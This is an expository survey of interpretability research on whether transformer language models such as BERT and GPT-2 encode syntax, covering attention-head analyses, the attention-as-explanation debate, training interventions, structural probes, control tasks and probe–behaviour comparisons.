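Anyone can compute the correct tree of a bracket string, but linguists have to supply the tree of an English sentence. In 2019 several groups compared the attention heads of BERT and GPT-2 with dependency trees, which link words directly to each other instead of grouping them under hidden symbols. In "The dog chased a cat", the root is "chased". "Dog" depends on it as its subject and "cat" as its object, and each article depends on its noun. A word's parent is the word it depends on. Every link joins two visible words, so a single entry in an attention matrix could correspond to a link.

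### Heads that follow one relation

In *What Does BERT Look At?*, Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019) treated each of the smaller BERT's 144 heads as a classifier that needs no training. For each word, the head's prediction is the other word that receives the most attention. They compared these predictions with the annotated links in newspaper sentences from the Penn Treebank. They tested links from child to parent and from parent to child, and reported the best head for each relation.

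Many relations are easy to guess from position alone. An article's parent is often the next word, and an object's verb is often two words back, as in "chased a cat". The baseline therefore picks the word at a fixed distance, whichever works best for each relation. It fails on "chased a small cat", where the verb is three words back.

Htut, Phang and colleagues (2019), in *Do Attention Heads in BERT Track Syntactic Dependencies?*, ran a similar test on the larger BERT, which has 384 heads, with a different treebank and without regard to the direction of a link. The accuracies of the best heads, in percent, were:

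| Relation | Smaller BERT | Fixed distance | Larger BERT | Fixed distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Article to noun | 94.3 | 51.7 | 96.3 | 56.7 |
| Object to verb | 86.8 | 40.0 | 86.4 | 40.5 |
| Subject to verb | 58.5 | 45.5 | 60.7 | 40.4 |
| Adjective to noun | 75.6 | 68.3 | 84.0 | 78.7 |
| Adverb to parent | 48.8 | 40.2 | 62.6 | 57.6 |

The results are far above the baseline for articles and objects but only a little above it for adjectives and adverbs. Picking the best of 384 heads could inflate the scores, but when Htut and colleagues picked heads the same way from a BERT with random weights, the best scored only 11% to 22%.

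These are small models by current standards, so the figures are mainly of historical interest. The larger BERT has more than twice as many heads as the smaller one, but its best heads for subjects and objects did only about as well. A model that does better on language tasks does not necessarily have heads that match the grammar more closely. RoBERTa, which has the same architecture as BERT, does better on these tasks because it was trained for longer on more data, but its heads did worse on most relations. Its best head for objects scored 69.3% and its best head for articles 74.4%.

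### No head for the whole tree

No single head came close to recovering complete trees. The best head in Clark and colleagues' study found the right parent for 34.5% of all words, compared with 26.3% for a baseline that always chose the next word.

Htut and colleagues also extracted a full tree from each attention matrix, using an algorithm that finds the tree joining all the words with the greatest total attention weight. The best trees were only slightly more accurate than a chain linking each word to its neighbour, even though the researchers supplied the correct root only for the trees.

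Different heads follow different relations, so a tree might still be spread across many of them. Clark and colleagues tested this with a probe that takes attention weights as its input. It gives the probability that word $i$ is the parent of word $j$ as

$$p(i \mid j) \propto \exp\Big(\sum_k w_k\, \alpha^k_{ij} + u_k\, \alpha^k_{ji}\Big)$$

where $\alpha^k_{ij}$ is the attention from $i$ to $j$ in head $k$, and training sets the weights $w_k$ and $u_k$. (Rao and colleagues later used a similar formula for protein contacts.) This probe found 61% of parents. A second version also received a fixed vector for each of the two words, so it could learn to trust the article head when one of the words is "the". It found 77%.

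A network given word vectors and the distance between words, but no attention, scored 58%. The second probe scored only 30% when its attention came from a BERT whose layers had random weights. So the trained attention matrices together contain a good deal of syntax that word identity and distance don't supply, but BERT itself may not combine its heads the way the probe does.

### The best-matching head in GPT-2

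Vig and Belinkov (2019), in *Analyzing the Structure of Attention in a Transformer Language Model*, scored the heads of the smallest GPT-2 differently. They computed the share of a head's total attention that falls on pairs of words with a dependency link:

$$\frac{\sum_{i,j} \alpha_{ij}\, \mathrm{dep}(i,j)}{\sum_{i,j} \alpha_{ij}}$$

Here $\mathrm{dep}(i,j)$ is 1 if words $i$ and $j$ are linked and 0 otherwise, and the sums run over 10,000 sentences from Wikipedia. The match was closest in the middle layers, where probes on hidden states had also recovered the most syntax.

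The head with the highest score, 0.42, attends to the previous token. Adjacent tokens in these sentences have a 42% chance of being linked, so a head that always attends to the previous token will get this score whatever the words are. Vig and Belinkov discovered this by also measuring how much each head's weights vary between sentences, which for this head was 0.004 on a scale from 0 to 1.

The chance that two words are linked in the syntax tree falls to 7% at a distance of five tokens and 2% at ten, so any head that favours nearby words will match the tree fairly well. Across all heads, the match score had a correlation of −0.73 with average attention distance. Vig and Belinkov's baseline for each layer was the share of all word pairs that are linked, whatever their distance, so part of the match in the middle layers may be due to distance alone. Allen-Zhu and Li's later method of subtracting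 the average weight at each distance would remove this effect.

### Why a weight is not a contribution

Attention delivers weighted value vectors, and these can differ greatly in length. Suppose a position gives a weight of 0.8 to a word with the value (0.1, 0) and 0.2 to a word with the value (0, 2). It receives

$$0.8 \times (0.1,\, 0) + 0.2 \times (0,\, 2) = (0.08,\, 0.4)$$

The second word contributes five times as much as the first, although the attention map shows it as four times less important.

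Different weights can also produce the same output. If three words have the values 1, 2 and 3, the weights (0.5, 0, 0.5) and (0, 1, 0) both give 2. In the smaller BERT, each value vector in a head has 64 numbers. Weights must meet 65 conditions to match all 64 numbers of the output and sum to 1, so with more than 65 tokens there are always other weights that give the same result. *Order in the Court* (2021) lists methods that address both problems. Kobayashi and colleagues take the length of the transformed vectors into account, and Brunner and colleagues remove the part of the weights that doesn't affect the output.

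Heads also put much of their weight on tokens that carry little information. In layers 6 to 10 of BERT, more than half of all attention goes to the separator, a token that marks the end of a passage. Clark and colleagues calculate that the separator would get about 1/64 if attention were spread evenly. In GPT-2, 57% of attention goes to the first token of the sentence, and in some heads the share exceeds 97%. Researchers now call such tokens attention sinks.

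The softmax helps explain why some of BERT's heads attend heavily to the separator token, since a head's weights must add up to 1 even when no token is relevant. Clark and colleagues suggest that attending to the separator lets the head do nothing. In the head that links objects to their verbs, words other than nouns mostly attend to the separator. From layer 5 on, small changes in the attention to the separator have very little effect on BERT's loss.

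An attention sink can distort the match between a head's attention weights and a syntax tree. For example, a head that attends from objects to their verbs might process the sentence "The dog often chased a cat", with a value vector of zero for the separator and one of length 2 for "chased". At "cat", the head gives "chased" a weight of 0.9 and so adds a vector of length 1.8. At "often", which is not an object, it gives the separator a weight of 0.97 and "chased" 0.03, so it adds a vector of length only 0.06.

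Clark and colleagues and Htut and colleagues both excluded such special tokens when finding the highest weight. "Chased" would then be the top word in both cases, and because "often" depends on "chased", the head would get credit for a relation it barely affects. Clark and colleagues report that excluding these tokens made little difference to the accuracy of most heads, so the exclusion probably does not explain their main results. Vig and Belinkov excluded attention to the first token, but their score depends on the size of the remaining weights, so a weight of 0.03 would add very little.

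Later layers also read hidden states that already mix several words, and the object head is in BERT's eighth layer. If each earlier layer replaced a fifth of every hidden state with material from other positions, only $0.8^7 \approx 21\%$ of the state at "chased" would still come from that word when the object head reads it. The rest could include the subject or the whole clause. (This is only an illustration, because the layers also transform what they carry.)

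### The dispute over attention as explanation

In the same year, researchers were debating whether attention weights explain a model's predictions. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, studied models that classify texts, answer questions or compare two sentences. Their main models used a recurrent network, rather than a transformer, to read the text in both directions and produce a hidden state for each word. A single attention step then averaged these states, and the model predicted from the average.

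In their first experiment, they compared the unmodified attention weights with two other measures of a word's importance. These were the gradient, which measures how strongly the output responds to a small change in the word, and the change in the output when they deleted the word. They used a rank correlation that is 1 if two measures put the words in the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated. For the recurrent networks, the average correlation between attention and the gradient ranged from 0.08 to 0.47, depending on the task and class.

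In two more experiments, Jain and Wallace changed the attention weights and kept the rest of the trained model fixed. In one, they shuffled the weights randomly among the words. In the other, they searched for weights as different as possible from the original ones that still gave almost the same output. For one negative film review, the model originally attended strongly to "waste" and gave a score of 0.01. With the weights found by the search, it attended to other words, such as "was", and the score was still 0.01. Random shuffling typically changed this score by only 0.006.

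This result probably arises partly because a recurrent network spreads information about "waste" to the hidden states of neighbouring words, so the model can still use that information after the attention weights shift. When Jain and Wallace used a simpler network that processes each word separately, the correlation between attention and the gradient rose to between 0.48 and 0.84.

Serrano and Smith reached a similar conclusion by removing tokens instead of rearranging attention weights. According to Kadem and Zheng's (2026) review, *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, removing the tokens that received the most attention often had little effect, while removing some that received little attention had a large effect.

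In *Attention is not not Explanation* (2019), Wiegreffe and Pinter replied that Jain and Wallace had detached the attention weights from the parameters that compute them. In a trained model, the attention weights can't be set freely for each text, because the same parameters have to produce the weights for every text. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) notes that Wiegreffe and Pinter, unlike Jain and Wallace, did not change the attention scores alone. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that a second set of weights with the same output does not invalidate the first, since attention could be one explanation among several.

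This dispute was about which input words matter for a prediction, and none of these experiments compared attention with a tree. Clark and colleagues responded that they wanted instead to know what BERT had learned, and they considered a head that follows a grammatical relation to be an important finding even if the model doesn't always use it. A head that finds the verbs of 87% of objects carries information about objects, even if Jain and Wallace could substitute other weights in a classifier.

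But their criticism does apply to the further claim that BERT's predictions depend on this pattern. If other weights can give the same output, the pattern may be unnecessary. This can also happen when whole networks are trained from scratch, since most of the models trained on brackets predicted well without stack-like attention.

### Removing heads

Researchers can test whether a model depends on a head by removing it. Kadem and Zheng report that Michel and colleagues zeroed the output of one head at a time in BERT and found that most of the 144 heads contributed little. Voita and colleagues trained an on-off switch for each head in a translation model, with a penalty for using more heads. According to Clark and colleagues, the remaining heads tended to have recognizable functions, some of them syntactic.

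These results suggest that the syntactic heads are useful to the model, but they don't isolate the effect of the attention pattern. Removing a head also removes its values, and setting its output to zero can produce hidden states unlike any that later layers received in training. Replacing the output with its average over many inputs reduces the second problem but not the first. Redundancy can also hide a head's role. If two heads both connect objects to their verbs, removing either one may change little, although removing both would seriously harm performance.

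Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023), in *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, point out that removing a head can also make it seem more useful than it is. Later layers might have learned to cancel the head's output. Removing the head would then leave the cancellation in place and damage the predictions, even if the model could have done equally well without either part. Chen and colleagues therefore intervened during training, when the model could still adapt.

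### Suppressing syntactic attention during training

Chen and colleagues trained versions of the smaller BERT from scratch and measured what they call syntactic attention structure at regular intervals. Following Clark and colleagues, they chose the best head for each relation, then computed the share of all links that these heads identified. Because the annotated relation determines which head is used for each word, the measure shows how well the heads have specialized, not whether the model has a complete tree.

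The attention score rose abruptly about 20,000 steps into training and then levelled off. The loss began to fall steeply at the same time and kept doing so until about step 30,000. During this fall, after the attention score had risen, the model's grammar also began to improve sharply. Chen and colleagues measured grammar with BLiMP, a set of 67,000 sentence pairs such as "These patients do respect themselves" and "These patients do respect himself". The model is right if it gives the acceptable sentence a higher score, so random guessing would be right half the time.

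The order suggests that grammatical ability depends on syntactic attention, but both could also result from some other change in the network. To test the connection, Chen and colleagues added a term to the training loss:

$$L = L_{\text{masked}} + \lambda \sum_{(i,j)} \left(\max_h \alpha^h_{ij} + \max_h \alpha^h_{ji}\right)$$

The sum runs over all pairs of words with a dependency link, as identified by an automatic parser, and each maximum is over all heads in all layers. A positive $\lambda$ penalizes attention between linked words, and a negative one rewards it. After 100,000 steps, the averages over three training runs were:

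| Syntactic attention | Masked-word loss | BLiMP | GLUE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left alone | 1.77 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Suppressed throughout | 2.02 | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| Encouraged throughout | 2.39 | 0.74 | 0.59 |
| Suppressed for the first 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 0.75 | 0.74 |

(GLUE is a collection of language-understanding tasks, for which the models received further training.)

When syntactic attention was suppressed throughout training, neither its sudden rise nor the sharp improvement in grammar occurred. Chen and colleagues conclude that syntactic attention is necessary for grammatical abilities to develop, but the table supports a weaker claim. The suppressed models still scored 17 percentage points above chance on BLiMP, compared with 24 for the ordinary ones, so they had learned much of the grammar in the test by other means. Chen and colleagues themselves say that the model eventually develops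 other ways to represent some of these abilities.

The damage also extended beyond grammar, with the GLUE score falling by 5 points and BLiMP by 7. Words with a dependency link are often the most useful clues to each other, and the penalty makes it harder to pass any information between them, including information about meaning. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the intervention may affect something closely related to syntactic attention. Penalizing attention between unlinked words at the same distances would show how much of the damage comes from restricting attention in general. Further evidence connecting syntactic attention to grammatical ability is that when they changed when the former appeared, the latter still improved only afterward.

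Encouraging syntactic attention did not improve the model's grammar, and it made the loss and GLUE scores much worse. A model whose attention matches the tree more closely can therefore perform worse. Chen and colleagues also found no correlation between syntactic attention scores and either loss or grammar across the MultiBERTs, 25 publicly released copies of BERT that differ only in their random seeds.

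Briefly suppressing syntactic attention at the start gave slightly better results than ordinary training, although the advantage faded with longer training. Chen and colleagues think syntactic attention competes with another strategy that relies more on distant words and their meaning. In the suppressed models, the loss began to fall faster at about step 6,000, and attention depended less on position. When suppression continued well past this point, the sudden rise in syntactic attention no longer occurred, even after the penalty ended. Models performed worst when the penalty ended while the change near step 6,000 was still under way.

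### Frozen random attention

If learned attention patterns are essential, a model that can't learn them should do badly. In *Is Random Attention Sufficient for Sequence Modeling?*, Dong, Noci and colleagues (2025) trained two restricted versions of a Llama-style next-token transformer. In Frozen-QK, the query and key matrices keep their random initial values. In MixiT, a fixed random matrix replaces the attention weights, so the model mixes positions the same way for every input.

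| Task | Standard | Frozen-QK | MixiT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia text (log perplexity, lower is better) | 2.78 | 3.07 | 3.73 |
| Educational web text (log perplexity) | 3.05 | 3.16 | 4.08 |
| Finding the value paired with a given key | 100% | 97.0% | 11.2% |
| Recognizing balanced round brackets | 95.8% | 97.4% | 96.2% |

Frozen-QK, which came close to the standard model on text, can learn where to attend even though its query and key matrices are fixed. Training can still change the hidden states that these matrices turn into queries and keys, so the attention patterns need not be random. Dong and colleagues found that Frozen-QK developed induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and attend to the token that followed it.

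MixiT is the better control because its attention can't depend on the words. On Wikipedia text, its perplexity was about 2.6 times that of the standard model, and it mostly failed to find the value paired with a key. But it did as well as the others on brackets. Similarly, Allen-Zhu and Li's models with fixed attention learned artificial grammars.

The gap on natural text shows that attention that adapts to the input helps there, but the benefit may not come from syntax. Looking up names and repeated phrases also requires such attention, and Dong and colleagues did not measure how well any of the models handled grammar. MixiT may also be a particularly weak form of fixed attention, because its random weights can be negative and are unrelated to distance, unlike Allen-Zhu and Li's averages over recent symbols. A model with such averages might do better on English, and testing it on BLiMP would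 show how much grammar a transformer can learn without attention that depends on the words.

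## Syntactic probes on models of natural language

Researchers can look for an English syntax tree in a model's attention maps or in its hidden states. The probes on generated trees predicted hidden ancestors from these states, but a probe for a dependency tree has to recover the links between the words in a sentence.

### The structural probe

Hewitt and Manning (2019), in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, treated the tree as a set of distances. The distance between two words is the number of links on the path between them. In "dogs chased small cats", both "dogs" and "cats" depend on "chased", and "small" depends on "cats", which gives these distances:

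| | dogs | chased | small | cats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dogs | 0 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| chased | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| small | 3 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| cats | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The probe is a single matrix $B$, the same for every sentence. Training adjusts it on sentences from the Penn Treebank, with the language model frozen, until for every pair of words

$$\lVert B(h_i - h_j) \rVert^2 \approx d(i,j)$$

where $d(i,j)$ is the distance in the tree.

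Suppose each hidden state has four numbers, and the last one relates to meaning. Let "dogs" be (1, 0, 0, 5), "chased" (0, 0, 0, −3), "small" (0, 1, 1, 1) and "cats" (0, 1, 0, 5). The squared distance is 2 between "dogs" and "cats" but 65 between "dogs" and "chased", so the distances between the raw states don't match the tree. If $B$ drops the last number, the remaining vectors have exactly the squared distances in the table.

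The example works because each link has its own direction, at right angles to the others, so the squared lengths along a path add up. Ordinary distances would not work for most trees. A verb with three dependents would have to lie halfway between each pair of them, which is impossible for three separate points. Hewitt and Manning found that squared distances gave better results but did not settle why. This geometric limit is probably part of the reason.

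The tree built from the predicted distances is their minimum spanning tree, the set of links that joins all the words with the smallest total distance. Suppose the probe predicts a distance of 0.9 between "small" and "cats", 1.2 between "dogs" and "chased", 1.4 between "chased" and "small", 1.6 between "chased" and "cats", and more for the other pairs. The spanning tree consists of the three shortest links, including the wrong one between "chased" and "small". It contains two of the three true links, so its attachment score is 67%. A chain that links every word to its neighbour would get the same score here.

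This score doesn't measure the direction of the links. A second probe supplies the direction by fitting $\lVert B h_i \rVert^2$ to a word's depth, the number of links between the word and the root. The parent in each linked pair is the word nearer the root.

### Results and baselines in 2019

Hewitt and Manning applied the probe to BERT and to ELMo, an earlier language model that uses recurrent networks instead of attention. These were the scores, in percent:

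| Vectors | Links found | Root found |
|---|---|---|
| None (chain of neighbouring words) | 48.9 | 2.9 |
| ELMo word vectors without context | 26.8 | 54.3 |
| The same, averaged over nearby words | 51.7 | 54.3 |
| The same, passed through an untrained recurrent layer | 59.8 | 64.4 |
| ELMo, layer 1 | 77.0 | 86.5 |
| Smaller BERT, layer 7 | 79.8 | 88.0 |
| Larger BERT, layer 15 | 82.5 | 89.4 |
| Larger BERT, layer 16 | 81.7 | 90.1 |

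The best layers of BERT are a little past the middle of the network, which has 12 layers in the smaller version and 24 in the larger one. Hewitt and Manning also limited the number of rows in $B$ and found no further gain beyond 64 or 128. That is a small part of a hidden state with 768 or 1,024 numbers. (An exact fit for a single 25-word sentence needs 24.)

ELMo's first layer and the untrained recurrent layer have the same size and take the same word vectors as input, so comparing them best isolates the effect of training, which added 17 points. The table has no untrained BERT, so BERT's lead over the baselines reflects differences in design and word vectors as well as training.

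The baselines also get part of the parse right without encoding a tree. A probe on word vectors without context identifies the root of more than half the sentences, presumably because the root is usually a verb. Linking each word to the next finds almost half the links in the parse tree.

### Control tasks

A probe trained on thousands of annotated sentences might learn the annotation itself, using the hidden states only to identify the words. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed measuring this capacity by giving each word in the vocabulary a random label and training the same kind of probe to predict it. The labels have nothing to do with grammar, so the probe can succeed only by memorizing each word's label.

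For part-of-speech tagging, the control label is one of the 45 tags. For dependency links, each word is randomly assigned one of three rules, which attach it to itself, to the first word of the sentence or to the last. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task. For ELMo's first layer, the results were:

| Task and probe | Real labels | Control labels | Selectivity |
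|---|---|---|---|
| Tags, linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Tags, one hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Tags, one hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |
| Links, bilinear | 89.0 | 82.4 | 6.6 |
| Links, one hidden layer of 1,000 units | 92.3 | 93.0 | −0.7 |

The large nonlinear probe predicted arbitrary links slightly better than real ones, so its 92.3% accuracy is weak evidence of what ELMo computed. Reducing the hidden layer to 10 units barely lowered accuracy on tags, so most of the larger probe's capacity was unnecessary for that task.

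Hewitt and Liang then used control tasks to compare layers. A linear probe tagged words with 97.2% accuracy from ELMo's first layer, 96.6% from its second and 96.3% from an untrained recurrent layer. By tagging accuracy alone, the second layer seems to have gained almost nothing from training. Accuracy on the control labels varied more, at about 71% for the first layer, 65% for the second and 76% for the untrained layer. Word identity was harder to read from the second layer, but the probe still found the tags. Hewitt and Liang suggest that the probe relied less on memorized words there and more on information the network had computed from context.

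The choice of probe also affects how much training appears to help. With a bilinear probe for links, the untrained layer scored 79.9% and ELMo's first layer 89.7%, a gap of 10 points. The structural probe, whose matrix must fit the distances between all pairs of words at once, gave a gap of 17 points. The two scores measure slightly different things, but scoring well without a trained network seems to be harder with the stricter probe.

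### Objections to control tasks

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the control task is too unlike language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but in the control task it always has the same tag. The ideal probe for such a task just memorizes each word's tag and assigns the most frequent tag to any word it has not seen.

In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a probe that prompts the language model itself reached 74.5% accuracy on random tags, only 20 points below its accuracy on real tags. This made it the least selective of the probes compared by this measure, although another test in the same paper suggested the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that success on random tags is due to the probe alone. A hidden state that identifies a word contains enough information to look up its tag, so the score also depends on the representation.

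Control tasks also test for only one shortcut, word identity. A probe could link each word to the nearest word of a suitable category, and do this far better than it memorizes arbitrary labels, without recovering a tree. High selectivity is therefore not enough to show that a representation encodes syntactic trees, although *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, takes it to mean that the representation genuinely encodes the property being probed.

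A control must test for the particular shortcut a probe could use. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) gives an example from outside syntax, using probes to predict whether copying a hidden state from a chain of reasoning will let a model solve a task. States from earlier positions succeed more often, so a probe could score well just by recognizing the position. The researchers therefore shuffled the true labels among states at the same position and retrained the probes. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the real probes beat the shuffled ones by an average of 0.28 in one model and 0.26 in the other. For syntax, one could similarly shuffle the labels "linked" and "not linked" among pairs of words the same distance apart in a sentence.

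### The case for the most accurate probe

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* also rejects the preference for simple probes. If the question is how much information the hidden states $h$ contain about a property $z$, a more accurate probe gives a better answer. The mutual information is

$$I(z; h) = H(z) - H(z \mid h) \;\geq\; H(z) - \text{average loss of the probe}$$

where $H(z)$ is the uncertainty about the property before one looks at the hidden states, and $H(z \mid h)$ is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. No probe can have an average loss below $H(z \mid h)$ on new data, so every probe underestimates the information, and the one with the lowest loss underestimates it least. By this argument, a linear probe that misses a nonlinear code has simply measured badly.

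The argument is correct. Processing can't add to the information about the tree that the words already contain, and even an untrained network can preserve all of it. Hewitt and Liang make the related point that a sufficiently powerful probe with enough data can learn any task from a lossless encoding. The amount of information therefore can't show what training has added. To find that out, researchers have to ask how easily a probe can extract the information.

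*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) measures how easily labels can be extracted from hidden states by the length of the message needed to send the labels to someone who already has the states. A good probe shortens the message, but the total length also includes the bits needed to describe or train the probe. One way to include these bits is to send the labels in batches and encode each batch with a probe trained on the earlier ones.

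Suppose there are 20,000 labels and 45 possible tags, so that encoding a label without a probe takes 5.5 bits. A probe on one layer learns the task after 1,000 labels, after which each remaining label takes 0.2 bits, for a total message of about 9,300 bits. A probe on another layer needs 10,000 labels to become equally good, and the message takes about 57,000 bits. Both probes reach the same final accuracy, but the tags were much easier to extract from the first layer.

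The paper applies description length to Hewitt and Liang's tasks, using a probe with two hidden layers that had shown low selectivity. It argues that description length, unlike selectivity, does not require searching for the right probe settings. A short description still doesn't show which cues the probe used, so the probe may have relied on distance or word meaning.

### Nonsense words

Readers can often guess a sentence's syntax tree from the meanings of its words. Someone who knows only that a sentence contains "dog", "chased" and "bone" can guess most of its links. Maudslay and Cotterell (2021) therefore tested probes on sentences with intact grammar but nonsense words, in the style of Lewis Carroll's "Jabberwocky". The probes did worse than on normal sentences, but in most cases still better than the baselines.

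The drop suggests that part of the usual score comes from meaning. The language model may also represent the grammar of the invented words less well than that of familiar ones, because the invented words were not in its training data. In that case, the lower score would accurately reflect a worse tree in the model.

### Distance and depth

An average score over newspaper sentences does not show which links a probe gets right. *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models* (Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues, 2025) breaks the score down by type of link. The probes were trained on layer 16 of the larger BERT and of two 7-billion-parameter next-token models, Mistral and Llama 2, using about 12,000 annotated sentences from the web.

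Besides the structural probe, they used the polar probe, which some of them had introduced in 2024. It keeps the distances and also uses the direction of $B(h_i - h_j)$ to show which word is the parent and what relation links the two. In the four-word example, the vector from "chased" to "dogs" is (1, 0, 0) and the vector from "chased" to "cats" is (0, 1, 0). If subjects always lay along the first axis and objects along the second, the probe could tell subjects from objects.

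Both probes did much better than a chain of neighbouring words, and better than distances between the raw hidden states. But their accuracy fell with the distance between linked words and with depth in the tree. For links ten levels down, it was no better than with the raw states. The predictability of the words had little effect.

Real sentences mix these factors, so Diego-Simón and colleagues also generated 80,000 sentences from templates. To test distance alone, they put adverbs between subject and verb, as in "The mouse quickly and silently moves". A distance of three words lowered the structural probe's accuracy on the subject-verb link by 40 percentage points. The polar probe's accuracy declined more slowly.

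The polar probe did worse when a second noun came between the subject and the verb. In "The mouse by the cat moves", the verb belongs to "mouse", but "cat" stands next to it. The probe tended to link "moves" to both nouns, and it produced more wrong trees than right ones. Errors were more frequent when the nouns were both singular or both plural, and when the verb form was ungrammatical. People make more agreement errors in some similar conditions, but they don't normally misread a sentence with one prepositional phrase. BERT, which can use the words on both sides of each word, did somewhat better.

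Hewitt had shown a more encouraging case in the Stanford NLP Group's *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes*. The structural probe on the larger BERT kept a singular subject and its verb close together in four sentences with increasing numbers of plural nouns between them. The trees had other errors, and some attached "the" to a verb. Hewitt presented the sentences as an illustration and left a full study to others.

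Diego-Simón and colleagues list three possible explanations for these failures. The probe may have learned to favour short distances, which works well in training because most links in the training sentences join neighbouring words. The language model might also encode the tree in a way that no linear map can recover, or encode it wrongly. Next-token models pose a further difficulty. The hidden state at "mouse" can't reflect the later word "moves", yet the probe has to place the two states at the right distance, and next-token training doesn't require the model to make that possible.

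If a probe often links the wrong noun to the verb in the template sentences while the model picks the right verb form, the probe's tree is not a good description of what the model used to pick it.

### The order of the layers

Hewitt and Manning's best layers are those where the whole tree is most readable. *Derivational Probing* (2025) examines at which layers different parts of the tree appear. It separates the macro structure, meaning the links between the main verb and its direct dependents, from the links inside each subject, object or prepositional phrase. In "The concert caused a major stir", the macro links join "caused" to "concert" and "stir", while the links from "the", "a" and "major" to their nouns belong to the smaller phrases.

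The researchers took 50,000 single-clause sentences from Wikipedia and parsed them automatically. For each layer they trained a structural probe on a weighted average of the hidden states up to that layer, and computed the attachment score $S(\ell)$ for each part of the tree. The expected layer is the average layer number, weighted by how much the score improved there:

$$E = \frac{\sum_\ell \ell\,\big(S(\ell) - S(\ell-1)\big)}{\sum_\ell \big(S(\ell) - S(\ell-1)\big)}$$

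If the score for subject phrases rises from 0.4 to 0.6 in layer 1 and to 0.8 in layer 2, then stays there, the expected layer is 1.5. If the score for macro links stays at 0.3 in layer 1, then rises to 0.5 in layer 2 and 0.8 in layer 3, the expected layer is 2.6.

In both sizes of BERT, the macro structure had the highest expected layer for all four sentence types. The study describes this as building the tree from the bottom up. In GPT-2, the expected layers for the different parts were close together.

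The order in BERT resembles the one found on generated trees, where probes could read low ancestors before high ones. The distance between words may explain part of this order, though. In the example, "caused" and "stir" are three words apart, while no link inside a phrase spans more than two. Diego-Simón and colleagues found that distance strongly affects such probes, and *Derivational Probing* doesn't compare macro links with phrase links of the same length. The expected layer also counts only improvements, so it leaves out whatever a probe can already read from the word vectors.

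The study then tests whether the layer at which the macro structure appears affects behaviour. Both sizes of BERT chose between sentences such as "The senators behind the brilliant architect avoid spicy dishes" and the same sentence with "avoids". The smaller model was right on 984 of 1,000 pairs and the larger on 983. The macro structure tended to appear too early in the smaller model's failures and too late in the larger model's. The researchers infer that there is a best range of layers for assembling the sentence. The evidence is suggestive at most, because there were only 16 and 17 failures and the two models showed opposite patterns.

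### Probe scores and grammatical behaviour

In *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes*, Agarwal, Jian and colleagues (2025) tested whether models with higher structural probe scores do better on grammar, as would be expected if the probes measured the syntax that a model relies on. They tested 32 open models with up to 8 billion parameters, including several from the GPT-2, Llama and RoBERTa families. They measured grammar with BLiMP, the collection of sentence pairs that Chen and colleagues also used.

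They trained three probes on each model: the structural probe, a variant that rotates and rescales the hidden states, and one that predicts each word's parent. To make word identity less useful to the probes, they subtracted the input word vector from every hidden state. They then applied the best layer's probe to the grammatical sentence of each BLiMP pair and tested whether the attachment score predicted the model's accuracy on the pairs.

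For the structural probe, an attachment score 10 points higher was associated with a BLiMP score only 1.3 points higher, and the relationship was not statistically significant ($p = 0.12$). The rotated variant gave a similar result, and the probe for parents showed no relationship. Only one of BLiMP's 13 types of grammatical phenomenon showed a significant link, the agreement between words like "themselves" and the nouns they refer to.

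Even that link may be accidental. Agarwal and colleagues also trained a control probe to predict how similar two words are in meaning, using only pairs with the same part of speech. Its score predicted accuracy on irregular word forms, which should be unrelated. With 13 phenomena and several probes, an occasional match by chance is unsurprising.

They also looked at single sentences, checking in four difficult sets of pairs whether the probe's tree contained the link that should settle the choice, such as the one between subject and verb. In three of the sets, the probe and the model were right or wrong together in only about 40–60% of cases for most models. Two unrelated coin tosses would agree half the time. Across all 67 sets in BLiMP, there were only 8 where at least five models had clearly better probe trees for the pairs they got right than for those they got wrong.

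Agarwal and colleagues conclude that probing does not predict grammatical performance at all, but their comparison between models does not support so strong a conclusion. With 32 models, a correlation must reach about 0.35 to be significant at the usual level, and the result for the structural probe corresponds to about 0.28. If the models are treated as independent, the data are consistent with any correlation from zero to 0.57. The models' BLiMP scores are also close together, so there is little variation for any probe to explain. The results on single sentences are better evidence because they compare each model with itself on thousands of pairs.

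So an attachment score is a poor substitute for a test of grammar. But the models could still be using the syntax they encode. Choosing between "avoid" and "avoids" requires both the subject's number and its link to the verb, and a model can get one right and the other wrong. A model may also use only a few links in the tree, in which case the score for the whole tree would mostly measure links it doesn't use. The probe's errors also weaken any relationship between the attachment score and performance on the grammar test. Agarwal and colleagues didn't change any hidden states, so their study can't show which information the predictions depend on.

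### Erasing syntax

The intervention that stays closest to probing removes whatever the probe reads. If a linear probe detects a property along a direction $u$ of length 1, one can delete that direction from every hidden state:

$$h' = h - (h \cdot u)\,u$$

Elazar and colleagues' amnesic probing trains a linear classifier to predict a property from the model's states, removes the directions the classifier uses, and repeats until no linear classifier can recover the property. The model then predicts words from the altered states. If it relied on the property, its predictions should get worse. Belinkov's review reports that a high probe score for a property did not reliably mean that removing it made predictions much worse.

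The deletion can also remove information unrelated to the property. Suppose the probe for "is a subject" uses the direction (0.8, 0.6), while the model represents plurals along (0, 1). Deleting the probe's direction turns a plural state (0, 1) into (−0.48, 0.64), which removes more than a third of the plural signal. If the model then produces the wrong verb form, the cause might be the loss of information about the plural rather than about the subject.

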